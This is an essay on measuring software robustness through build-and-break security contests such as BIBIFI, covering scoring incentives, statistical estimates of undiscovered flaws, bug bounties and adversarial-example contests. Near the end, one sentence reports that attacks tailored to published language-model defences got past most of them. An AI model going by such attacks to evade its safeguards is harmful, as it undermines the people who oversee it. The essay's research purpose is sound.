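Twelve of the fixed values were initialisation vectors. Many encryption methods need a fresh vector for each message so that two identical messages don't look identical once encrypted. One team used the phrase "This is an IV456" every time. Anyone who reads that line of code can see the problem, but to prove it under BIBIFI's rules a breaker has to recover a secret from the encrypted data. The flaw may take ten minutes to find and days to prove, and the breaker earns points only for the proof.

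One log program in the sample encrypted its file but had no way to detect changes to it. Nobody exploited this flaw, although it is one of the first things a security reviewer would check. The program stored events in JSON, a text format with strict punctuation, before encrypting them, so most blind changes to the encrypted file would have produced text that the program couldn't read. A breaker might have needed a large number of attempts to find a change that produced a valid false record.

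Organisers could accept less than a full exploit for flaws of this kind. For a fixed initialisation vector, a breaker might submit two encrypted files that begin with identical blocks, which a script can check, and earn perhaps 30 points instead of 100. The organisers would have to list the acceptable kinds of evidence beforehand, and builders would sometimes lose points for a weakness that nobody could have exploited in practice. But breakers would probably report nearly every such flaw, since they could earn 30 points for ten minutes' work.

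Organisers could also find some of these flaws without breakers by running a code-analysis tool on every submission. Votipka and colleagues say that existing tools can detect fixed initialisation vectors, for example, but they don't expect tools to catch most of the flaws in their sample, because those were usually in the design.

A full audit by the referee takes much more work. Two people audited 94 programs in six months, spending two to three working days on each, including labeling the flaws. That is about six working days for each of the 42 additional flaws. A contest can't wait six months for its results, but after the prizes are awarded, one person could audit ten programs in about a month and estimate how much the breakers had missed.

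### Which breakers found more

The 65 teams in Secure Log submitted about 380 breaks each on average, and most of their points came from correctness errors. A team that worked for 80 hours would have had about 13 minutes per break, so most breaks can't have been very difficult. Parker and colleagues point to the log's commands, which had so many options that breakers could keep trying unusual combinations. A breaker who can prove a 25-point error in 13 minutes earns about 115 points an hour, which is a higher rate than for an exploit that takes more than 52 minutes.

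The organisers wanted more attention on security, so they gave the later problems simpler interfaces and, at least in Multiuser DB, lowered the cap from ten breaks per program to five. In the ATM contest, breakers earned about half their points from correctness errors and half from security flaws. In Multiuser DB, the share from security was larger. After allowing for differences between teams, Parker and colleagues estimate that a breaking team found about four more security flaws in ATM than in Secure Log, and about ten more in Multiuser DB than in Secure Log.

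The simpler interfaces probably mattered more than the lower cap, because the average team didn't come close to the cap in either contest. In theory, a lower cap favors exploits, since a breaker with only five submissions for a program can earn 125 points from five correctness errors or 500 from five exploits. Breakers in Multiuser DB also benefited from the looser limit on security breaks and from reusing tests on several programs.

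Parker and colleagues also ran a regression on 141 breaking teams to see which team characteristics were associated with success. Each additional member was associated with about 1.2 more security flaws found. They think larger teams can cover more programs because reading code for flaws is easy to divide among people.

Thirty-four of the teams (24%) reported using fuzzing or code-analysis software, but this made no measurable difference to their scores or the number of security flaws they found. Such tools mostly find crashes and similar faults, while the security flaws in these contests usually came from bad design or misused encryption. The result shouldn't count against fuzzing in general, which found more than half of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, where proving a flaw usually meant supplying an input that crashed the program. The BIBIFI figure also relies on teams' survey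 answers and doesn't measure how well they used the tools.

Teams that had also qualified as builders found about four more security flaws than those that hadn't. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 7.92. Parker and colleagues suggest that someone who has just built a cash machine knows where another builder is likely to go wrong. In the points-per-hour model, building would reduce the hours each flaw takes.

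Another explanation is that builders who qualify are better programmers. Of the 26 breaking teams that hadn't qualified, 18 had tried to build a program and failed, and eight hadn't tried. The comparison is therefore mostly between teams that succeeded at building and teams that failed. To separate skill from experience, organisers could pick some applicants at random to skip the build phase, but few people would want to enter on those terms.

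Building may also give breakers blind spots. In Votipka and colleagues' sample, 42 of the 94 programs lacked a protection that the specification didn't spell out, such as a defence against replayed messages. A team that never thought of replayed messages while writing its own program is unlikely to test for them in another team's. An average of 27 teams looked at the programs in each contest, so somebody usually thought of the attack. In a class of four or five teams who have all taken the same course, every team could easily miss it.

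### Work that earns nothing

For some flaws the number of points per hour is zero, however quickly a breaker finds them.

Some of the flaws that breakers leave alone lie outside the specification. In Multiuser DB, users sent their passwords to the server as plain text, and the organisers told everyone to assume that the network was safe. This kept the problem manageable, but teams gained nothing by encrypting the connection or by reporting that another team hadn't. In the ATM contest, the performance tests ran one transaction at a time, and Parker and colleagues note that builders had no incentive to handle several at once. A program that miscounts when two people withdraw from the same account at the same time would be disastrous in a real bank, but in the contest it would probably have won as many points as one that handles this correctly.

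Organisers could offer a small prize for the best report of a flaw that the specification doesn't cover, and have people judge the reports. It would be unfair to deduct points from the builder, who did what the specification asked. But without a deduction, builders would still have no reason to prevent such flaws, and the prize would mainly help the organisers write a better specification next time.

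Other flaws break the rules of the problem but cause harm that the referee can't confirm. One ATM program encrypted the contents of its messages but not the web headers around them. An attacker on the network could change a header so that the receiver threw away a genuine message. The referee rejected breaks that showed only a lost message, so this attack alone earned no points.

Breakers also earn nothing for showing that a program is hard to maintain. One Multiuser DB team wrote its access checks four times in different parts of its program. When it found that the checks were wrong, it corrected one copy and forgot the other three. A breaker could earn points for the three remaining errors, but not for the duplication that caused them. Votipka and colleagues found that teams who kept such code in one place made only 36% as many simple mistakes, so the contest does reward tidy code to some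 extent. But tidy code helps most when somebody has to change the program a year later, and BIBIFI ends after the fix phase.

A contest could include some of that later work. After the break phase, the organisers could change the specification and give each program to a different team to update. That team and the original builder would both earn points if the update was quick and added no flaws. This would add at least a week to a contest that already lasts about six, and many builders didn't even repair their own programs. Judges could instead read the code and mark it for clarity, but this would take much longer than checking fixes, and the judges would often disagree.

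Finally, breakers may never look closely at some programs. Of the 142 programs that Votipka and colleagues started from, 57 had no breaks, apparently not counting correctness errors. Some of these programs were probably secure, and others may have bored or intimidated the breakers. In their sample, programs with more breaks tended to have more security flaws in total, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This is some evidence that breakers chose their targets well, but the total includes the flaws they exploited, so the two numbers would rise together to some extent even if they had chosen badly.

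The simplest remedy is to assign targets. If the organisers of Secure Log had told each of the 65 teams to examine five programs, and had spread the assignments evenly, every program would have had at least five teams. At four hours per program, a team working 40 hours would spend half its time on assigned programs and the rest on programs of its own choice. Some teams would have to read languages they didn't know, and a team with a special skill, such as finding memory errors in C, would spend less time using it.

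Assigning a program doesn't ensure that anybody reads it carefully. Organisers could award points for each program a breaker examines, even if the breaker finds nothing, but a breaker could then open the file, wait an hour and claim the points. This is the problem of the measured task again, because the organisers want careful reading but can observe only that a team says it has finished.

Gersbach and colleagues suggest that companies use planted bugs to estimate how many people are searching and how far into the system they have got. Contest organisers could check a breaker's coverage in a similar way, by planting a moderately difficult flaw in each program after the build phase and paying for coverage only if the breaker finds it. Breakers might stop reading once they had found it, so it would be better to plant between zero and three flaws and not reveal how many. Doing this by hand for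 61 programs in a dozen languages would be a lot of work, although AI agents in SWE-Duel have since planted flaws that a program's visible tests don't catch.

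## How far a contest score measures robustness

Suppose breakers spend ten hours on each of two programs. Program A has three flaws that each take about an hour to find, and program B has 30 that each take about 100 hours. If finding a flaw is largely a matter of chance, the breakers will probably find all three flaws in A and about three of the 30 in B. Both builders then get the same resilience score, assuming the flaws are of the same kind.

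The breakers need only about 20 minutes to find the first flaw in A, because they could come across any of the three. The first flaw in B takes more than three hours to find, so B is harder to break into when the contest begins. After the builders repair what the breakers found, A has no flaws left and B has 27. The next flaw in B takes about 3.7 hours to find, hardly longer than the first.

The number of flaws found, the number present and the effort needed to find the next one are three different quantities. A contest measures the number found. Users and attackers of the software mostly care about the effort, while the people who have to repair it care most about the number present.

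### What a clean record means

A program without a single break may be sound, or the breakers may have barely looked at it. Suppose half of the programs in a contest have one security flaw and the other half have none. If each breaker who examines a flawed program has a chance q of finding the flaw, and k breakers examine a program and find nothing, the chance that it is flawed is

(1 − q)ᵏ / (1 + (1 − q)ᵏ).

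| Breakers who examined the program and found nothing | Chance it is flawed, if q = 30% | Chance it is flawed, if q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 26% | 48% |
| 10 | 3% | 45% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 35% |

If ten breakers examine a program and find no flaw, that is good evidence that it has no easy flaws, but almost no evidence about hard ones. The organisers of BIBIFI also didn't know how many breakers had examined each program, because their servers received breaks but had no record of anyone who read a program for a day and gave up.

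Organisers could ask breakers to log their hours. If breakers find flaws at a constant average rate and have spent H hours on a program without finding one, the rate could still be as high as 3/H flaws an hour. At that rate, the chance of finding nothing is e⁻³, or about 5%. A program that survives 60 hours could still have a flaw that takes about 20 hours to find, and one that survives six hours could have a flaw that takes two. Breakers might exaggerate their hours, but they would have little reason to if the log didn't affect their scores.

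### What BIBIFI could still show

Ruef and colleagues had planned to measure success by final scores, but too few builders submitted fixes for that to work. Parker and colleagues instead looked only at whether breakers had proved at least one security flaw in a program.

Recording only whether anyone broke a program keeps duplicate reports from affecting the result. But a broken program gets the same result whether it has one flaw or five, and a sound program gets the same result as one nobody examined. The measure is also of little use for comparing programs when almost all of them fail, as happened in the ATM contest.

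The clearest result was about programming languages. Before anyone attacked, C and C++ teams led teams using statically typed, memory-safe languages by 113 points (95% confidence interval 34 to 192) and teams using dynamically typed languages such as Python by about 133 points (51 to 215). Breakers then proved a security flaw in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs: five of nine in Secure Log, all seven in ATM and all five in Multiuser DB.

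The 11-fold difference that Parker and colleagues report between these programs and those in statically typed languages comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4. The regression multiplies the odds by 0.089 for a program in a statically typed language, and 1/0.089 is about 11. What this does to the probability depends on the starting point:

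| Chance that a C or C++ program has a flaw found | Same chance in a statically typed language | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (as in Secure Log) | 10% | 5.6 |
| 81% (17 of 21) | 27% | 3.0 |
| 95% | 63% | 1.5 |

The confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.089 runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the odds could be anywhere from a fiftieth to about half as high. For dynamically typed languages the interval runs from 0.07 to 2.12, so it is unclear whether they were safer than C.

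Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Parker and colleagues tried every combination of their candidate factors and kept the model with the best balance of fit and simplicity, which tends to make the remaining factors look more certain than they are. When they analyzed only the first two contests, students from the online course had ship scores 119 points higher than other teams, and longer programs were significantly more likely to have a security flaw found. Neither result remained significant after they added data from Multiuser DB, but the language result did.

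The teams also chose their own languages, and the regression can adjust only for the differences between teams that the researchers measured. Breakers may have examined the C programs more closely, since they could see which language each program used and knew where C programs usually fail.

The kinds of flaw help somewhat in judging the cause. None of the seven C and C++ programs in ATM had a memory-safety crash, yet breakers found a security flaw in all of them, so a safer language wouldn't by itself have prevented those flaws. In Secure Log, all five broken C and C++ programs had crashes, so the language probably did cause some of the difference there.

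Assigning languages at random would settle the question, but few people would enter a contest that might make them write in a language they don't know. Organisers could avoid this problem by using AI agents as builders, though the answer would then apply to AI agents.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Ecologists who count species have a similar problem, because a survey of a forest misses the rarest ones. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Estimating and comparing richness with incidence data and incomplete sampling*, explain a method that Chao first derived for estimating the size of animal populations. It uses only the number of species found in exactly one sample and the number found in exactly two. If many species turned up only once, the survey has probably missed many others.

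In a contest, each breaker is a sample and each distinct flaw is a species. Let S be the number of flaws found, f1 the number found by exactly one breaker and f2 the number found by exactly two. Chao's lower bound on the total number of flaws is

S + f1² / (2 · f2).

If breakers find 20 flaws, and only one breaker finds each of eight flaws while exactly two find each of another four, the lower bound on the total is 20 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 28. At least eight flaws probably remain undiscovered.

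The formula is easy to derive if all flaws are equally hard to find. If there are N flaws and each has λ finders on average, the number of finders per flaw roughly follows a Poisson distribution. About N·e^(−λ) flaws then have no finder, N·λ·e^(−λ) have one and N·λ²·e^(−λ)/2 have two. Squaring the number of flaws with one finder and dividing by twice the number with two gives N·e^(−λ), the number that nobody found.

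This assumption fails in the example. With eight flaws found once and four found twice, λ would be 1, and only about two flaws should have three or more finders. Eight do, so some flaws must be much easier to find than others. When flaws differ in this way, the formula gives a minimum. *STADS* (2018), which applies methods for counting species to software testing, notes that this minimum becomes an unbiased estimate when the undetected flaws and those found only once are about equally hard to find.

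The estimate is also imprecise. In this example, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 7.5, nearly as large as the estimate of eight flaws. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that simple estimators like this one tend to underestimate the total when some species are much rarer than others and the sample is small.

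Similar methods are already used for software. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a system that predicts how many bugs a crowd of paid testers has yet to find, so that the manager can decide when to stop paying. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, of which seven appear in only one batch and two appear in exactly two batches. The method predicts a total of 24 bugs, and Chao's simpler formula gives 12 + 49/4 = 24.25.

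In a build-and-break contest, however, the scoring rules affect the counts. The table shows what happens to the example if they change slightly.

| Situation | S | f1 | f2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| Breakers steer away from each other, so two flaws have one finder instead of two | 20 | 10 | 2 | 45 |
| The program has 20 more flaws, so hard that breakers find only two of them, once each | 22 | 10 | 4 | 34.5 |
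| Nobody merges the duplicate reports of two flaws that had two finders each | 22 | 12 | 2 | 58 |

The second row shows the effect the split rule is meant to have. When breakers look in different places, their findings overlap less than they would by chance, which raises the formula's estimate of how many flaws remain. When breakers trade flaws, or all learned the same attacks in the same course, their findings overlap more and the estimate falls.

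In the third row, the true total rises by 20 but the estimate rises by only 6.5, because flaws that almost nobody can find barely affect the counts.

Missing fixes distort the estimate most. Without a fix, two reports of the same flaw are counted as two flaws with one finder each. If nobody had merged the reports of any of the four flaws with two finders, f2 would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. A common variant that avoids this would give an estimate of 144. In Secure Log, builders' fixes covered less than a quarter of the accepted breaks, so an estimate based on its raw counts would be meaningless. The formula also doesn't work for the privacy and integrity breaks in Secure Log and ATM, because the referee couldn't tell which flaw a breaker had used.

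Organisers have two better options. One is to plant flaws. If breakers find 15 of 20 planted flaws (75%) and 30 natural ones, the estimated total of natural flaws is 30/0.75 = 40. This assumes that both kinds are equally hard to find. Natural flaws may well be harder to find, in which case there are more than 40.

The other option is an audit by people who haven't seen the breaks. Suppose the breakers find 140 flaws and the auditors find 60, including 40 that the breakers also found. The breakers have then found two thirds of the flaws the auditors found. If they found the same share of all the flaws, the total is 140 × 60/40 = 210. Votipka and colleagues found 42 flaws that BIBIFI's breakers had missed, but they had access to the breakers' exploits while reading the code, so their overlap with the breakers can't be used to estimate the total.

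### The next flaw

The same counts can also give a rough measure of the effort needed to find a new flaw. If the eight flaws with three or more finders in the example have five finders each, the breakers have made 8 + 8 + 40 = 56 reports, not counting repeats by the same team. Eight of these, or 14%, are of flaws that only one team found. The statistician I. J. Good, who credited the result to Alan Turing, showed that this share is roughly the chance that the next report would be of a new flaw, so breakers of the same kind should find about one new flaw in every seven reports.

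Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose this fraction as a guide to whether a company should release a program. They argue that the number of remaining defects is a poor guide, because ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. If each report comes from an ordinary user, the share of defects reported once estimates the proportion of users who will encounter an undiscovered defect.

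They call the fraction an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, estimates from samples of 50 reports averaged 8.1%, compared with a true value of 7.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of the samples. In the other 43%, a company relying on it would have been too optimistic.

Breakers also behave differently from ordinary users. A breaker will try replaying an encrypted deposit message in the first hour, which a customer at a cash machine will never do. The 14% in the example therefore describes what further breakers would find, not the risk to customers. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about fuzzers, whose reports reflect how they generate their inputs.

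Repairs can also expose new flaws. Suppose a server crashes whenever a user with a long name logs in. Every breaker reports the crash, so it doesn't count as a flaw found once. After the builder repairs it, the server checks these users' access rights for the first time, and those checks may be wrong. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that a flaw hidden behind another can't affect more users than the one in front of it. This holds only until someone repairs the flaw in front, so they treat each estimate as valid only for the current version. BIBIFI has no second break phase, so nobody looks for flaws that the fixes uncover.

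### Security as a price

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring the effort of breaking a system in money. He defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already judge ciphers this way, by estimating what an attacker would have to spend on computers. If breaking a system costs $1,000, it is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can use the same attack ten times.

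Schechter's method works out the cost to break a product from what people will accept for a flaw in it. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for a working exploit against a competitor's product, and somebody sells it one. A criminal could have bought the exploit at the same price, so the competitor's product costs at most $5,000 to break. The company also offers $20,000 for every flaw in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $20,000 would have an incentive to report it, so the company can claim that its product costs at least $20,000 to break. The two prices show that the company's product is more secure, until the competitor repairs the flaw. Schechter suggests having a trusted third party confirm the purchase without revealing the exploit, so that the company doesn't pay for its competitor's repairs.

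A fixed reward of $20,000 would waste money at first, because the company would pay that much even for flaws that take an afternoon to find. Schechter therefore suggests starting low and raising the reward over time. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but will get nothing if somebody else reports it first. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a version in which the reward returns to its starting level after each report. The price at which a tester claims the reward shows how hard that flaw was to find. For programs A and B from the start of this section, testers would claim three small rewards for A and then none, but would keep claiming larger rewards for B.

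Ozment supports the idea but raises several objections:

- It is expensive. A company that advertises a reward has to keep paying it, and new flaws often turn up just after release, when customers use the product in ways that testers didn't foresee.
- Every report leads to a repair, and customers may take a long list of repairs as a sign of poor quality.
- The company has to pay for reports that security researchers used to send for free.
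- Testers need copies of the product, and some people may sign up only to get one.

He also notes that the unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, since it includes the tester's trouble and risk in reporting a flaw. A reward may go unclaimed because the flaws are hard to find or because few skilled people have heard of it. An advertised price of $20,000 is therefore stronger evidence of robustness if the company can also say how many people tried to claim it. A criminal who can use one flaw against thousands of customers may value it at much more than the reward.

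Ozment's most fundamental objection comes from the work of Eric Rescorla, who questioned whether finding and repairing flaws makes software more secure. The data in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* don't rule out that people go on finding vulnerabilities in a program at the same rate for years. Such a program resembles B, in which repairing three flaws out of 30 made the next one hardly any harder to find. In his later dissertation, Ozment found evidence that the rate was falling for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. He also found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently discover the same flaws, which wouldn't happen often if a program had a nearly endless supply of them. Whether repairing flaws makes software more secure may differ between programs.

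The objections matter less for a contest, where the programs are small and nobody's reputation depends on them. After awarding the prizes, organisers could spend a month offering a rising reward for each exploit against the five best programs. If testers sold the first exploit for one program at $50 and left $2,000 unclaimed for another, the difference would be better evidence of the two programs' relative robustness than a gap of a few points in the resilience score.

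### What later attackers did to the winners

The most direct test of a contest score is to let stronger attackers try the winners later. Researchers have done this with image classifiers.

TSAIL's defence won the NIPS 2017 contest with an average accuracy of 95.3%. It cleans each image with one network before an ordinary classifier labels it. Attackers in the contest couldn't study it beforehand. In 2018, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini attacked a published version of the method with full knowledge of how it worked. An attacker with that knowledge can treat the cleaning network and the classifier as one long classifier and calculate which small change to the image will fool it. Their adaptive attack reduced the published version's accuracy to 0%.

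The runner-up, iyswim, had resized each image by a random amount and added random padding, so that an alteration designed for one position wouldn't work in another. Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner designed alterations that worked on average over many random resizings, which also reduced this defence's accuracy to 0%. That figure is for the random resizing alone, whereas the contest entry had combined it with a classifier trained to resist attacks. They also examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on making the attacker's calculations difficult. They defeated six of these completely and one partly.

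The winning method in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers could query the defences, held up better under later testing. The contest scored a defence by how large an alteration the attackers needed, which is closer to a measure of effort than a success rate is. The winning team used TRADES, a method that trains the classifier on altered images. Its inventors had reported about 56% accuracy under attack on a standard collection of small images. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a stronger set of attacks on the same model and measured about 53%.

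That is a small drop, but a classifier that gets nearly half of the altered images wrong is still not robust in any practical sense. The 2018 contest had identified a method whose measured strength was real but modest, whereas the top-ranked method in 2017 had almost no strength against an informed attacker. The queries may explain the difference, but the leading defences of 2018 were also of a different type, and two contests aren't enough to separate the two effects.

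In 2025, researchers who tested published defences for language models likewise reported that attacks designed for the particular defence got past most of them.

Organisers can include some of this scrutiny before they announce a result. After the first ranking, they could publish the code of the ten leading defences, give attackers another month and report the new scores beside the old. A defence that falls from 95% to 12% should probably not win. The extra month costs money, and the result still depends on how good the participating attackers are.

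### Comparing one year with another

Organisers who run a contest every year can tell from the scores whether the builders are improving only if some conditions stay the same.

BIBIFI changed its task each time, and the task affected the results more than the programming language did. In the regression by Parker and colleagues, the odds that breakers found a security flaw in a program were about 103 times higher in ATM than in Secure Log, and about 32 times higher in Multiuser DB. The ATM figure is somewhat exaggerated because breakers found a flaw in nearly every ATM program. The later tasks gave breakers more to attack, so the higher odds don't show that builders got worse between spring and autumn 2015.

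Even on the same task, scores depend on how much time breakers have. With ten breaker-hours each, programs A and B both lose points for about three flaws. With 100 hours each, A still loses points for about three, but B loses points for about 19. A longer break phase would therefore lower some builders' scores more than others. Organisers should fix the number of breaker-hours for each program, or at least record it.

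Contest organizers should set what attackers are allowed to see. An attacker with the source code can design an adaptive attack that one who sees only the system's outputs can't, so a score of 80% against attackers with the code may be a better result than 95% against attackers without it.

The attackers are the hardest part of a contest to keep the same, because people learn. Organisers can instead keep the old entries and run them against the new ones. The figures in this invented example are the average percentage of images that defences label correctly.

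| | First year's attacks | Second year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First year's defences | 60 | 40 |
| Second year's defences | 90 | 75 |

The published scores rise from 60 to 75, a gain of 15 points. But the new defences score 30 points higher than the old ones against the old attacks and 35 points higher against the new attacks. The published gain is smaller because the attacks also improved.

Testing every entry against the same attacks works best when each attack is a program that anyone can run again. SWE-Duel's organisers did something similar by having one fixed solver try every task, so that an author's result didn't depend on which opponents the author faced. To use an AI model as a reference opponent for several years, organisers need a copy they can store, since a company may withdraw a model that it offers only as a service.

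Old attacks also become a poor test if defenders can train on them. The second year's defenders may score 90 against the first year's attacks because they studied them, without being any better at resisting new ones. Organisers could keep a few reference attacks secret and use them only for scoring. In a contest for human teams, they could add three programs from earlier years, with dates and names removed, to the list that breakers receive. If this year's breakers find twice as many flaws in those programs as the earlier breakers did in the same number of hours, the breakers have improved, and organisers can take that into account when judging the new builders.
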